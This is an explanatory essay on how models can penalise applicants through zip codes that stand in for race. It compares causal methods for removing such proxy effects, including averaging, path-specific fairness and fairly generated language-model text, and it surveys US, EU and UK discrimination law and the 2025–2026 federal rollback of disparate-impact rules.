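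Removing a protected trait from prices also moves money between groups. *Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Hardy, 2023) gives the example of Tom and Jane, who have identical careers and each use $1 million to buy a pension at 65. Tom gets $6,500 a month and Jane gets $5,000, presumably because women tend to live longer. If the insurer averaged the price of a dollar of monthly pension with equal weights, both would get about $5,650. Tom would then subsidize Jane, and if enough men responded by not buying, the average price would no longer cover the insurer's costs. Lindholm and colleagues mention this risk but don't measure it.

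### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging out race does not make approval rates equal, and may not change them at all. In the example of the officers who went by family history, the averaged scores are 64% in the north and 56% in the south. A lender with a threshold of 60% therefore still approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. It approves 74% of white applicants and 26% of Black applicants, the same as before the correction.

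The averaged scores in that history also fail the three most common tests of fairness between groups. The groups' average scores differ. Black and white applicants with the same score had different approval rates. Among those the officers approved, 71% of Black applicants and 24% of white applicants live in the low-scoring zip code. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) found a similar result in its own model and called it puzzling. It seems less puzzling given that the method was meant only to stop a variable from standing in for race. A variable that predicts the outcome for some other reason keeps its weight, even if it is distributed unevenly between the groups.

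When the whole south is redlined, an applicant's own race has no separate effect, so the coefficient-shift test does not detect the redlining and averaging does not remove it.

Later steps can also undo the correction. Huang and Hooker cite insurance research finding that a fair model of costs doesn't guarantee fair prices, because companies also adjust prices to demand. If customers in one neighbourhood are less likely to shop around, a company may charge them more even when its cost estimates are free of any proxy.

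### How much of the effect to remove

In the invented city, averaging removes the direct effect of race but keeps the zip code's remaining weight, which implies that the lender may use the zip code. If it may not, some or all of that weight must also be removed, and how much depends on how one judges the path.

Most work on path-specific fairness requires the protected attribute to have no effect on predictions along unfair paths, but does not constrain the size of its effect along justified ones. A model that doubled a legitimate difference between groups would still meet this requirement. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* addresses this with causal predictive parity, which requires the protected attribute to have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome along justified paths.

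The invented city example concerns the back-door path, so the table compares spurious effects, in percentage points. A spurious effect is the part of a gap that arises through back-door paths.

| | Officers went by race | Officers went by family history | Officers went by zip code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target if the path is unfair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target if it is justified, from records of race and zip code | 0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
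| Target if it is justified, with family history also on record | 0 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Blind model | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| After averaging out race | 0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

For a lender that knows only race and zip code, averaging hits the "justified" target in all three histories, while the blind model misses it in two. This is the best argument for averaging. It also shows that the condition is useful, since the blind model's zip-code penalty is plainly excessive when the officers went by race.

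The target is less sensible when the lender learns about family history but still scores applicants by zip code alone. Past approvals then contain a spurious effect of 7.2 points, and "no less" would require the lender to raise the southern penalty from 9.6 points to 15, which no lender should do. The condition makes sense only if the model can use the variable that carries the effect, here family history.

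A zero target is harder to reach. If the model has no other inputs, everyone must score 60%. If it also has the bank branch, deleting the zip code isn't enough, for the reason given earlier. A better approach is to train on race, zip code and branch together, so that the branch doesn't pick up weight that belongs to the other two, and then apply the averaging method to both race and zip code. Everyone scores 60% again. If the lender also had income, it would keep the weight that reflects its own predictive value.

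The choice depends on why the zip code matters. Matching the real outcome is much safer when Y is a flood claim than when Y is somebody's decision. It seems right for flood risk, but with officers who redlined, it would preserve their 4.6-point gap in full, because the condition treats past outcomes as the standard.

A score can meet the condition even when the decision based on it does not. When the officers relied on family history, the averaged score meets the condition, but applying the threshold widens the gap from 3.8 points to 48.

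The two targets can also conflict. Edström and colleagues prove that a model can ignore a protected attribute and still preserve an allowed input's effect only if that effect is the same at every value of the attribute. In the earlier example, living in the south meant 20 fewer points for white applicants and 40 fewer for Black applicants. A model without race must use one number for both groups, and the average, 30, is wrong for both.

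### Trying it on reoffending scores

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* runs its test on the COMPAS program. A hypothetical court rules that the program's predictions may differ between racial groups because of age and sex, which are the common causes, but not because of race itself or because of prior offences and charges, which are mediators. The replacement model is built with a method that adjusts each defendant's record. The method ranks a non-white defendant's number of prior offences among comparable non-white defendants, then replaces that number with the one at the same rank among white defendants.

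The table shows how many percentage points each path adds to the rate for non-white defendants compared with white ones.

| Path | Actual reoffending | COMPAS | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect (offences and charges) | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious (age and sex) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on the direct and indirect paths. Both models pass on the spurious path because their effects are statistically indistinguishable from the 3.2-point effect in actual reoffending. But each estimate has a margin of error of more than a point, and a smaller dataset would have made passing even easier. An equivalence test, like the one Huang and Hooker used on insurers, would better check whether two effects match.

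This replacement method would be awkward to apply to zip codes because, unlike offence counts, they have no natural order for ranking. An analyst would have to choose an order, for example by average income, before moving anyone from one zip code to another.

### What removal costs in accuracy

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measured how much removing each path's effect increases prediction error. They trained a model for each of the eight possible combinations of direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove, then averaged the error added by removing each effect over the six possible orders of removal. For COMPAS, they based the error measure on the chance that the model scores a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender.

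Removing the indirect effect lowered ranking accuracy by about 12% and cut the racial gap by 5 points. Removing the spurious effect lowered accuracy by about 6% and cut the gap by 3 points, so it lost slightly less accuracy for each point. Removing the direct effect barely lowered accuracy.

These losses are large, given that an ordinary model's ranking accuracy on the same data is only about 75% and guessing gets 50%. The constraints probably explain them. A model could cancel the effect of prior offences with little loss of accuracy by adding points to one group's scores, but that would be a direct effect of race, which the constraints also restrict. The model therefore has to give up some of the information prior offences provide about everyone.

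On a public dataset of credit-card customers, with gender as the protected attribute, removing the indirect effect caused a 5% loss and narrowed the gap by 1.5 points. The other two effects were too small to matter. Age was the only common cause in that analysis, and age and sex were the only ones in the COMPAS analysis. Neither dataset included addresses, so a lender can't use these figures to estimate what it would lose by closing a back-door path through zip codes.

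Plecko and Bareinboim use their results to dispute earlier papers that found little or no conflict between fairness and accuracy. They are right that a constraint can't improve a model's fit to the recorded outcome, but that outcome sometimes reflects prejudice. In the invented city, the zip code explains only about 1% of the variation in past approvals, and if the officers based their decisions on race, all of that 1% is due to prejudice. A lender would then lose nothing useful by removing the zip code's influence. Edström and colleagues likewise call some loss of accuracy expected and even desirable.

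Fair tuning starts with an ordinary neural network and retrains it with two penalties. The first applies when predictions still respond to a protected attribute. The second applies when an allowed input's influence drifts from what it was in the original network, and is meant to keep allowed inputs from standing in for protected attributes. Because the method measures influence as a rate of change, it can also handle continuous attributes such as age.

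They tested it on COMPAS data, with race, sex and age as protected attributes and with prior offences and the charge as allowed inputs.

| Model | Accuracy | Ranking accuracy | Remaining influence of race, sex and age | Change in influence of allowed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69% | 75% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fair tuning, both penalties strong | 66% | 69% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on protected attributes only | 64% | 69% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
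| Averaging out protected attributes | 63% | 68% | 0.00 | 0.34 |

Here, fair tuning loses no more accuracy than the alternatives and distorts the allowed inputs far less. Most of the 6-point loss in ranking accuracy probably comes from age, because Plecko and Bareinboim found that removing the direct effect of race barely reduced accuracy.

The comparison is not an entirely fair test of averaging. Edström and colleagues plugged in the average age and the most common race and sex, whereas the formula requires averaging the predictions over the groups. The two methods aren't equivalent in a neural network, and scoring everyone as a member of the most common group can shift all the scores at once and push people across a threshold.

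A rule requiring equal impact could indirectly hurt the people it is meant to help. Huang and Hooker cite research suggesting that companies invest less in accurate models when they expect such a rule.

### Language models that write about people

A lender's model produces one number, but a language model can describe a person with many attributes. For example, an analyst testing an employment service with fictional data might ask for a story about a 40-year-old female job applicant, including her education, employment status and salary. Sex may affect all three directly, and education may then affect employment status and salary. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes a way to remove chosen effects from such text without retraining the model.

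Their system works outside the language model.

1. One model reads the request and lists the facts that the user supplied and the facts that the story needs.
2. The system estimates from survey data how those facts go together in the real population.
3. It gets a causal graph, either from a library or from another language model's proposal.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which variables, such as education, may still carry a difference. The system adjusts the survey data to match, using the same rank-preserving method as in the COMPAS example.
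5. It draws a complete set of facts from the adjusted data and instructs the language model to write a story that contains them.

Okanović and colleagues tested this with four open models of between 4 and 31 billion parameters. They used three US surveys from 2023 and one artificial population, with 8,192 records from each. The outcomes were salary, diabetes and marijuana use. Removing all three kinds of effect cut the average gap between groups from 6.6 points to 0.5. Removing only the spurious effect cut the spurious part of the gap from 3.0 points to 0.1. When the user allowed salary differences that arise through education, the gap between men's and women's salaries in the artificial population fell from 9.3 points to about 4.2 and no further, as intended.

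Prompting alone did badly even at the easier task of reproducing the real gaps. With Llama 3-8B, a plain prompt missed the survey gaps in final outcomes by an average of 4.1 points, and a prompt that included the correct percentages missed them by 12.4 points. The new system missed them by 0.6 points.

That is a good result, but the adjusted survey data determine every fact, and the language model only has to repeat them, which it did at least 98.7% of the time. This method wouldn't help with a model that reads a real application and recommends a decision, because the applicant's address is then a fact that the system can't redraw.

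The system is also weakest on back-door paths. It treats all the background variables as one block, so a user can't keep differences due to age while removing those due to region. Exceptions for justified variables apply only to causal paths, so even if region mattered for a good reason, such as flooding, its effect would have to be kept or removed along with those of the other background variables. To remove a spurious effect, the software replaces the non-causal link between race and background with an arrow from race to background, then removes the effect as it would any causal effect. This suggests that the arrow's direction matters less for removing a gap than for judging it.

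### The data that removal needs

All of these methods except deletion require data on people's race or sex, at least during training, which is odd for a company trying to avoid using either. EU rules, for example, bar insurers from basing prices on sex, directly or indirectly, and Lindholm and colleagues conclude that an insurer generally has to collect data on customers' sex to be sure it complies. The averaging formula doesn't need a new applicant's race, because everyone gets the same weights. But training the model requires the race of enough past applicants, and US lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask for it.

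Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require companies to collect and disclose such data and to use statistical models that isolate the predictive power of legitimate variables. Customers may object to handing over more personal information, and Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem.

Estimating race is a poor substitute for recording it. Suppose the officers based their decisions on race, and the lender has race labels that are right for 90% of applicants in each group, with random errors. The southern penalty should be zero, but training with those labels and then averaging them out leaves 4.1 of the original 9.6 points. If the labels are right 80% of the time, 6.7 points remain. The labels capture only part of the effect of race, and the model attributes much of the rest to zip code.

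Accurate data on some customers may be more useful than guesses about all of them. *A new method for discrimination free insurance pricing and real-world impacts* (Richman, 2022) presents a version of the averaging method for missing data, using a neural network that learns several predictions at once. With this method, a lender could ask a sample of borrowers to volunteer their race, though those who agree may differ from those who don't.

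## What discrimination law says about links that are not causal

Removing a proxy's influence takes data and work and reduces accuracy somewhat, so many companies will do it only if the law requires it. Discrimination law has two main doctrines, and both require a causal link. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and whoever uses the rule can't justify it. As Lady Hale explained in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), direct discrimination requires a causal link between the attribute and the treatment, while indirect discrimination requires one between the rule and the disadvantage.

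A back-door proxy can fail the first requirement and meet the second. Suppose the lender in the invented city refuses everyone in the southern zip code, where 370 of the 500 applicants are Black, and family history alone explains why race and address go together. Changing an applicant's race would not change the answer, so race doesn't cause the refusal. The rule does cause the gap between the groups, though. Let D be the decision, and let R be 1 if the lender uses its rule and 0 if it gives everyone the same answer. With G(r) = P(D = 1 | A = 0, do(R = r)) − P(D = 1 | A = 1, do(R = r)), the rule's effect on the gap is

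G(1) − G(0) = (74% − 26%) − 0 = 48 points.

The formula sets the rule but only observes race. It therefore counts the whole disadvantage, whichever way the arrows between race and address point.

### From the attribute to the treatment

US courts generally look for intent in a disparate-treatment case. A lender that avoids the south because Black people live there has that intent, even if its policy mentions only zip codes. Knowing about a correlation is not enough to show intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave military veterans priority for state jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The legislature could foresee the effect on women but hadn't chosen the policy to produce it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but a lender that knew its model's scores differed by race and kept using it would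 have a similar defence.

European law does not generally require intent to harm, and its leading case on neighbourhoods looks a lot like redlining. In a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ hung customers' meters six or seven metres above the ground, compared with about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, complained that she couldn't read her meter.

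In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), the EU Court of Justice ruled that Nikolova could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. The practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Court left that question to the Bulgarian judges, but said they could consider CHEZ's claim that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering, and its failure to offer proof of the tampering because it considered the matter common knowledge. If the judges found no such reason, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, and CHEZ would have to show that preventing fraud required it.

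The 130 white applicants in the south of the invented city are in much the same position as Nikolova. The ruling doesn't depend on why Roma families lived in that district, or on whether every resident was Roma. Direct discrimination depends on the company's reason. That reason is easy to ask about when a manager decides where to hang meters, but much harder when training sets a model's weight.

### From the rule to the disadvantage

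The US doctrine of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma, passing scores on general aptitude tests, or both, for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. White employees without diplomas who had taken the better jobs before the requirement existed performed satisfactorily.

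The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but still ruled unanimously against the company, because Congress had aimed Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The company could keep a requirement that excluded Black workers only if business necessity justified it, which meant showing that the requirement was related to the job.

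Congress wrote a version of this test into Title VII in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. EU and UK law ask whether the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The company that hired only people with degrees, and so hired few believers, would pass if the work needed a degree. The one that hired only from the north would need a reason such as emergency call-outs.

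It is hard to identify which practice to challenge in a trained model. When the invented lender deleted the zip code, its model used the bank branch instead, and the gap in approvals fell only from 48 points to 38. A lender could then argue that the zip code caused just 10 points of the gap. In employment cases, Title VII lets a worker challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. Most machine-learned models fit that description fairly well.

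#### Whether anyone must explain the gap

*Essop* addressed whether claimants must explain why a test disadvantages their group, which is the question that matters most for back-door paths. The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before seeking promotion. Ethnic-minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and older candidates at about 37% of the rate of younger ones. Nobody knew why. The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to establish the reason, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the law had never required an explanation, and that the claimants needed to show only that the test produced the disadvantage.

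Lady Hale added that the reasons can vary widely. A height requirement disadvantages women because of biology, and a demand for full-time work does so because society expects them to look after children. The employer need not control the reason, and the reason need not be unlawful. On this view, a claimant in the invented city wouldn't have to prove whether her race influenced her address or her grandparents' history explained both. She would have to show that the rule disadvantaged Black applicants and that she suffered the same disadvantage. The second requirement excludes people who would have lost anyway, such as a candidate who failed the Home Office test because he didn't finish it.

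In the same judgment, the Court decided a second appeal, about prison chaplains whose pay rose with length of service. Muslim chaplains earned less on average because the Prison Service had not employed them on salaries until 2002, when it had thought there were too few Muslim prisoners. The Court accepted that this was a disadvantage the Prison Service had to justify under the law, even though nothing about being Muslim makes a person's service shorter. The chaplain who brought the claim still lost, because the Prison Service was moving to a shorter pay scale and the judges accepted the transition as proportionate.

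#### An American dispute about who caused the correlation

US case law is less settled. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas nonprofit challenged how a state agency distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The nonprofit argued that this kept poorer Black families out of the suburbs. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home sales, rentals and home loans, allows disparate-impact claims.

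The majority also imposed what it called a "robust causality requirement". A claimant who shows a statistical gap must also identify a policy that causes it. The justices feared that defendants would otherwise adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. The case went back to the trial judge, who ruled against the nonprofit in 2016, finding that it hadn't identified a specific policy.

Appeals courts have since disagreed about what the defendant must have caused. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), the landlord required every adult resident to prove legal immigration status. In Virginia, 36.4% of Latinos and 3.6% of other people lacked that status. The landlord argued, in effect, that its tenants' immigration status caused the disparity. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, said the figures were enough to show that the policy caused a disparate impact.

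The Fifth Circuit took a narrower view in 2019, in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property*. Landlords in the Dallas area refused tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers, and most voucher holders were Black. The majority rejected the discrimination claim partly because the landlords weren't responsible for where Black families lived before the policy began.

This reasoning would defeat most claims about back-door proxies, because a lender can nearly always say that it didn't create the link between race and zip code. It is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power hadn't created North Carolina's segregated schools, but the Supreme Court mentioned the inferior education they gave Black pupils as a reason to examine the diploma requirement rather than to excuse it. The Fourth Circuit's reading seems better, because under it courts look at what the policy did to people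 in the society that actually existed.

### Whether a model can discriminate directly

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, argue that in EU and UK law some models discriminate directly even if nobody involved is prejudiced. The distinction matters because companies can rarely justify direct discrimination, while a lender that discriminates indirectly can still try to justify it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice ruled that insurers couldn't use sex to set premiums, even though it helps to predict claims.

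Their argument applies when the proxy has an "inextricable link" to the protected attribute and the model's use of it significantly influences the outcome to someone's disadvantage. Judges have found such links in a few cases.

- A decision based on pregnancy is a decision based on sex.
- In a country that doesn't let same-sex couples marry, a rule that favours married people discriminates directly by sexual orientation.
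- In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a British council let people of pensionable age swim for free. The state pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so the council discriminated directly against men aged 60 to 64.

UK judges require an exact correspondence, where everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected attribute. Not everyone with the attribute has to be disadvantaged, as men over 65 also swam for free. The EU Court has been less strict. It said in 2021 that banning only large religious, political or philosophical signs at work could be direct discrimination, although some people wear large signs for political reasons.

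Weerts and colleagues suggest that direct discrimination requires the attribute to determine the criterion, whereas a statistical link would be enough for indirect discrimination. Judges often test this by asking whether the person would have avoided the treatment but for the attribute. For example, a woman would not be pregnant but for her sex.

Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with US census data. The category "husband" is gendered by definition, so its link to sex is almost certainly inextricable. In the same data, all 23 people born in Laos were Asian or Pacific Islander, but they doubt that a court would accept birthplace as a proxy for race in the same way. The sample is tiny, and nothing suggests that these people would have been born elsewhere but for their race. The EU Court had already ruled in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth can't by itself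 establish their ethnic origin.

A zip code fails both versions of the test. The southern zip code also disadvantages 130 white applicants, so it does not correspond exactly to race. If race and address share a cause, a Black southerner would still live in the south if her race were different. Weerts and colleagues draw the same common-cause graph and note that a variable in it can statistically reveal race without being an effect of race. Their framework would therefore leave most zip-code penalties to the law on indirect discrimination.

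A combination of inputs might qualify even if none of them does alone. If a boys' school started admitting girls in a particular year, having attended it reveals little about a younger graduate's sex, but having attended it and being over a certain age identifies only men. A flexible model can find many such combinations, which is a problem for the proposal because a small enough group of applicants will often belong to one race by accident. If the only three applicants from a street were all Black, living on that street would satisfy an exact-correspondence test. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that a search through many combinations will produce chance findings. Asking whether the link would exist but for race helps to remove them, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that question makes little sense for race. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge these criticisms and keep the question because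 courts use it.

The threshold is another weakness. A lender that refused a wholly Black district might be liable with no defence, while one white family in the district could turn the same refusal into indirect discrimination. *CHEZ* avoids that odd result by looking at the company's reason. But Weerts and colleagues set aside cases that depend on a decision-maker's mental processes, because judges have no test for them that could be applied to a machine.

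That leaves out the case that most resembles ordinary prejudice, in which past loan officers marked down Black applicants and a model turned the penalty into a penalty on the south. Race is then the reason that the zip code has any weight. A claimant could point to the EU Court's wording, which covers keeping a practice, as well as introducing one, for reasons related to ethnic origin. A lender that learned why its model penalised the south, and kept the penalty, would at least face awkward questions in court. It remains open whether a European court would call this direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues report that, in the US, most scholars have assumed that leaving the protected attribute out of a model avoids disparate treatment, unless someone picked the other inputs to disadvantage a group.

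### State rules that name proxies

Some US states have started to address proxies in their laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, in force since January 1, 2026, bans employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that result in discrimination against employees in a protected class. It also forbids employers "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". Both bans cover recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and employers must tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. According to Pearlman, Slowik and Young, in *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers' Use of AI*, Illinois was among the earliest states to outlaw this use of zip codes explicitly.

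An earlier draft, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would only have stopped employers who used predictive analytics from considering a zip code "when used as a proxy for race" to reject an applicant. The final Act covers every protected class and doesn't require a rejection.

The Act doesn't define "proxy", so judges or the state's human rights department will have to. An employer that prefers people who live nearby because staff must reach the site in 20 minutes uses the zip code to stand in for distance, which presumably isn't what the legislature meant by a proxy. A model that learned its zip-code penalty from prejudiced managers is much more likely to count, but proving it would take something like the coefficient-shift test and the managers' old decisions. The zip-code clause doesn't cover other substitutes, such as a bank branch, but the ban on discriminatory effects could, and that ban is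 probably the more important of the two clauses. Neither clause mentions business necessity. The Act also protects "employees", which it defines without mentioning ordinary job applicants, although a ban on discriminatory recruitment would make little sense if it didn't protect them.

The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. The definition requires no causal link from race to the proxy, so it covers back-door proxies as well as mediators. Employers may not use an automated system or selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates against applicants or employees, though they keep the usual defences. Either side can cite the employer's testing for bias, or the lack of it, as evidence. Colorado's draft test for life insurers also relies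 on correlations, checking whether a variable's weight changes when race is added to a regression.

Older state laws can also apply to proxies. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones, and that the company hadn't tested its models for disparate impact. A college's default rate is similar to a zip code, since a lender that uses it judges applicants by the people around them. The allegations never went to trial, so the case gives little guidance on what a court would accept as a justification.

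Lenders are contesting this trend. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block a new disparate-impact rule in New Jersey, which it says pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

### The federal retreat

Federal policy has moved the other way since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026) and the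 Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

#### Lending

The most important change for lenders is a CFPB rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in credit. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, states that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The agency had never taken this position before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and the rule took effect on July 21.

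The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the statutes. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other attributes. Since 1977, federal regulators had relied instead on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that cited *Griggs* and said courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB replies that Congress did not enact those reports as law.

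Opponents have a good counterexample in the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. Like ECOA, it contains no language about effects, yet *Inclusive Communities* applied disparate impact to it. The CFPB answers that a neighbouring clause protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, all excuse conduct that would otherwise be intentional discrimination. This difference between the two laws is real but gives the CFPB only weak support, and the CFPB concedes that Congress added the appraisers' clause long after the original provision.

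Opponents also point out that ECOA requires courts to consider the extent to which a violation was "intentional" when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations aren't intentional. The CFPB thinks the word may refer to degrees of intent, such as purposeful or reckless conduct. That reading is possible, but it isn't the most natural one.

Courts will make the final decision, because since *Loper Bright* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. ECOA protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court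 later strikes the rule down.

#### Housing

Housing law has changed less. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act, including the step-by-step test that allocates the burden of proof. HUD (2026) still described this as a proposal in August, when it added a plan to remove similar provisions from its Title VI rules. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, points out that disparate impact claims under the Act would survive because they rest on court decisions. Judges would have to work out the standard themselves, so the disagreement between the Fourth and Fifth Circuits would matter more. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac repealed its own fair-lending rule in February (Cooley, *FHFA Repeals Fair Housing and Fair Lending Rule*, 2026).

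### What this means for back-door proxies

Whether anyone can still challenge a back-door proxy now depends heavily on what the model decides.

| Decision | Federal agencies' position | Who can still bring a federal disparate-impact claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The employment regulator stopped pursuing such claims in 2025 | Workers, under Title VII |
| Home loans and rentals | HUD has proposed deleting its rules | Borrowers and tenants, under the Fair Housing Act |
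| Car loans, credit cards and other credit | The CFPB says the claim doesn't exist | Unclear until courts rule on ECOA |
| Schools, transport and other federally funded programmes | Several departments have repealed their rules | Nobody, under Title VI |

The last row is the starkest because only federal agencies could still act on disparate impact under Title VI. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs could sue under it only for intentional discrimination.

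Claims of intentional discrimination remain available everywhere, and supporters told the CFPB that these cover a creditor who deliberately uses a proxy. But a lender whose model learned a zip-code penalty from other people's prejudice hasn't deliberately used one. The distinction between intent and effect mattered in *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring case. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says that Workday's screening software repeatedly rejected him for jobs. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims, which made up most of what was left of the case, to continue.

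Relying on intent also gives a lender a reason not to run the tests that would reveal a proxy, since it can't intend an effect it has never measured. Disparate-impact law gives it a reason to run them, because an untested model is a risk to the company. State law and private suits will keep some of that pressure on national lenders. For this reason, one commenter told the CFPB, banks would probably not reorganise their compliance work.

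HUD's strongest objection is that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations toward racial balancing, which HUD says the Constitution forbids. An organisation must look at race to find out whether its decisions have a disparate impact, and it may then adjust them to equalise outcomes between groups and avoid liability. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the case behind the New Haven firefighters' exam data, gives this concern some support. The city threw out the exam results because too few minority candidates had done well enough for promotion, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination.

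The objection is much weaker against removing a proxy than against balancing outcomes. Averaging out race applies the same weights to every applicant and sets no target for either group. In one version of the invented city's history, it left a 48-point gap in approvals unchanged. A law could require this correction without requiring equal results, although a court that objected to any use of race, even in training, might reject that too.

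For now, different rules can apply to the same model within one bank. If the bank refuses a Black southerner a mortgage based on the model's score, she can rely on *Inclusive Communities* to demand a justification for using the zip code. If it refuses her a car loan based on the same score, her claim depends on how a judge reads "on the basis of" in ECOA, or on which state she lives in.
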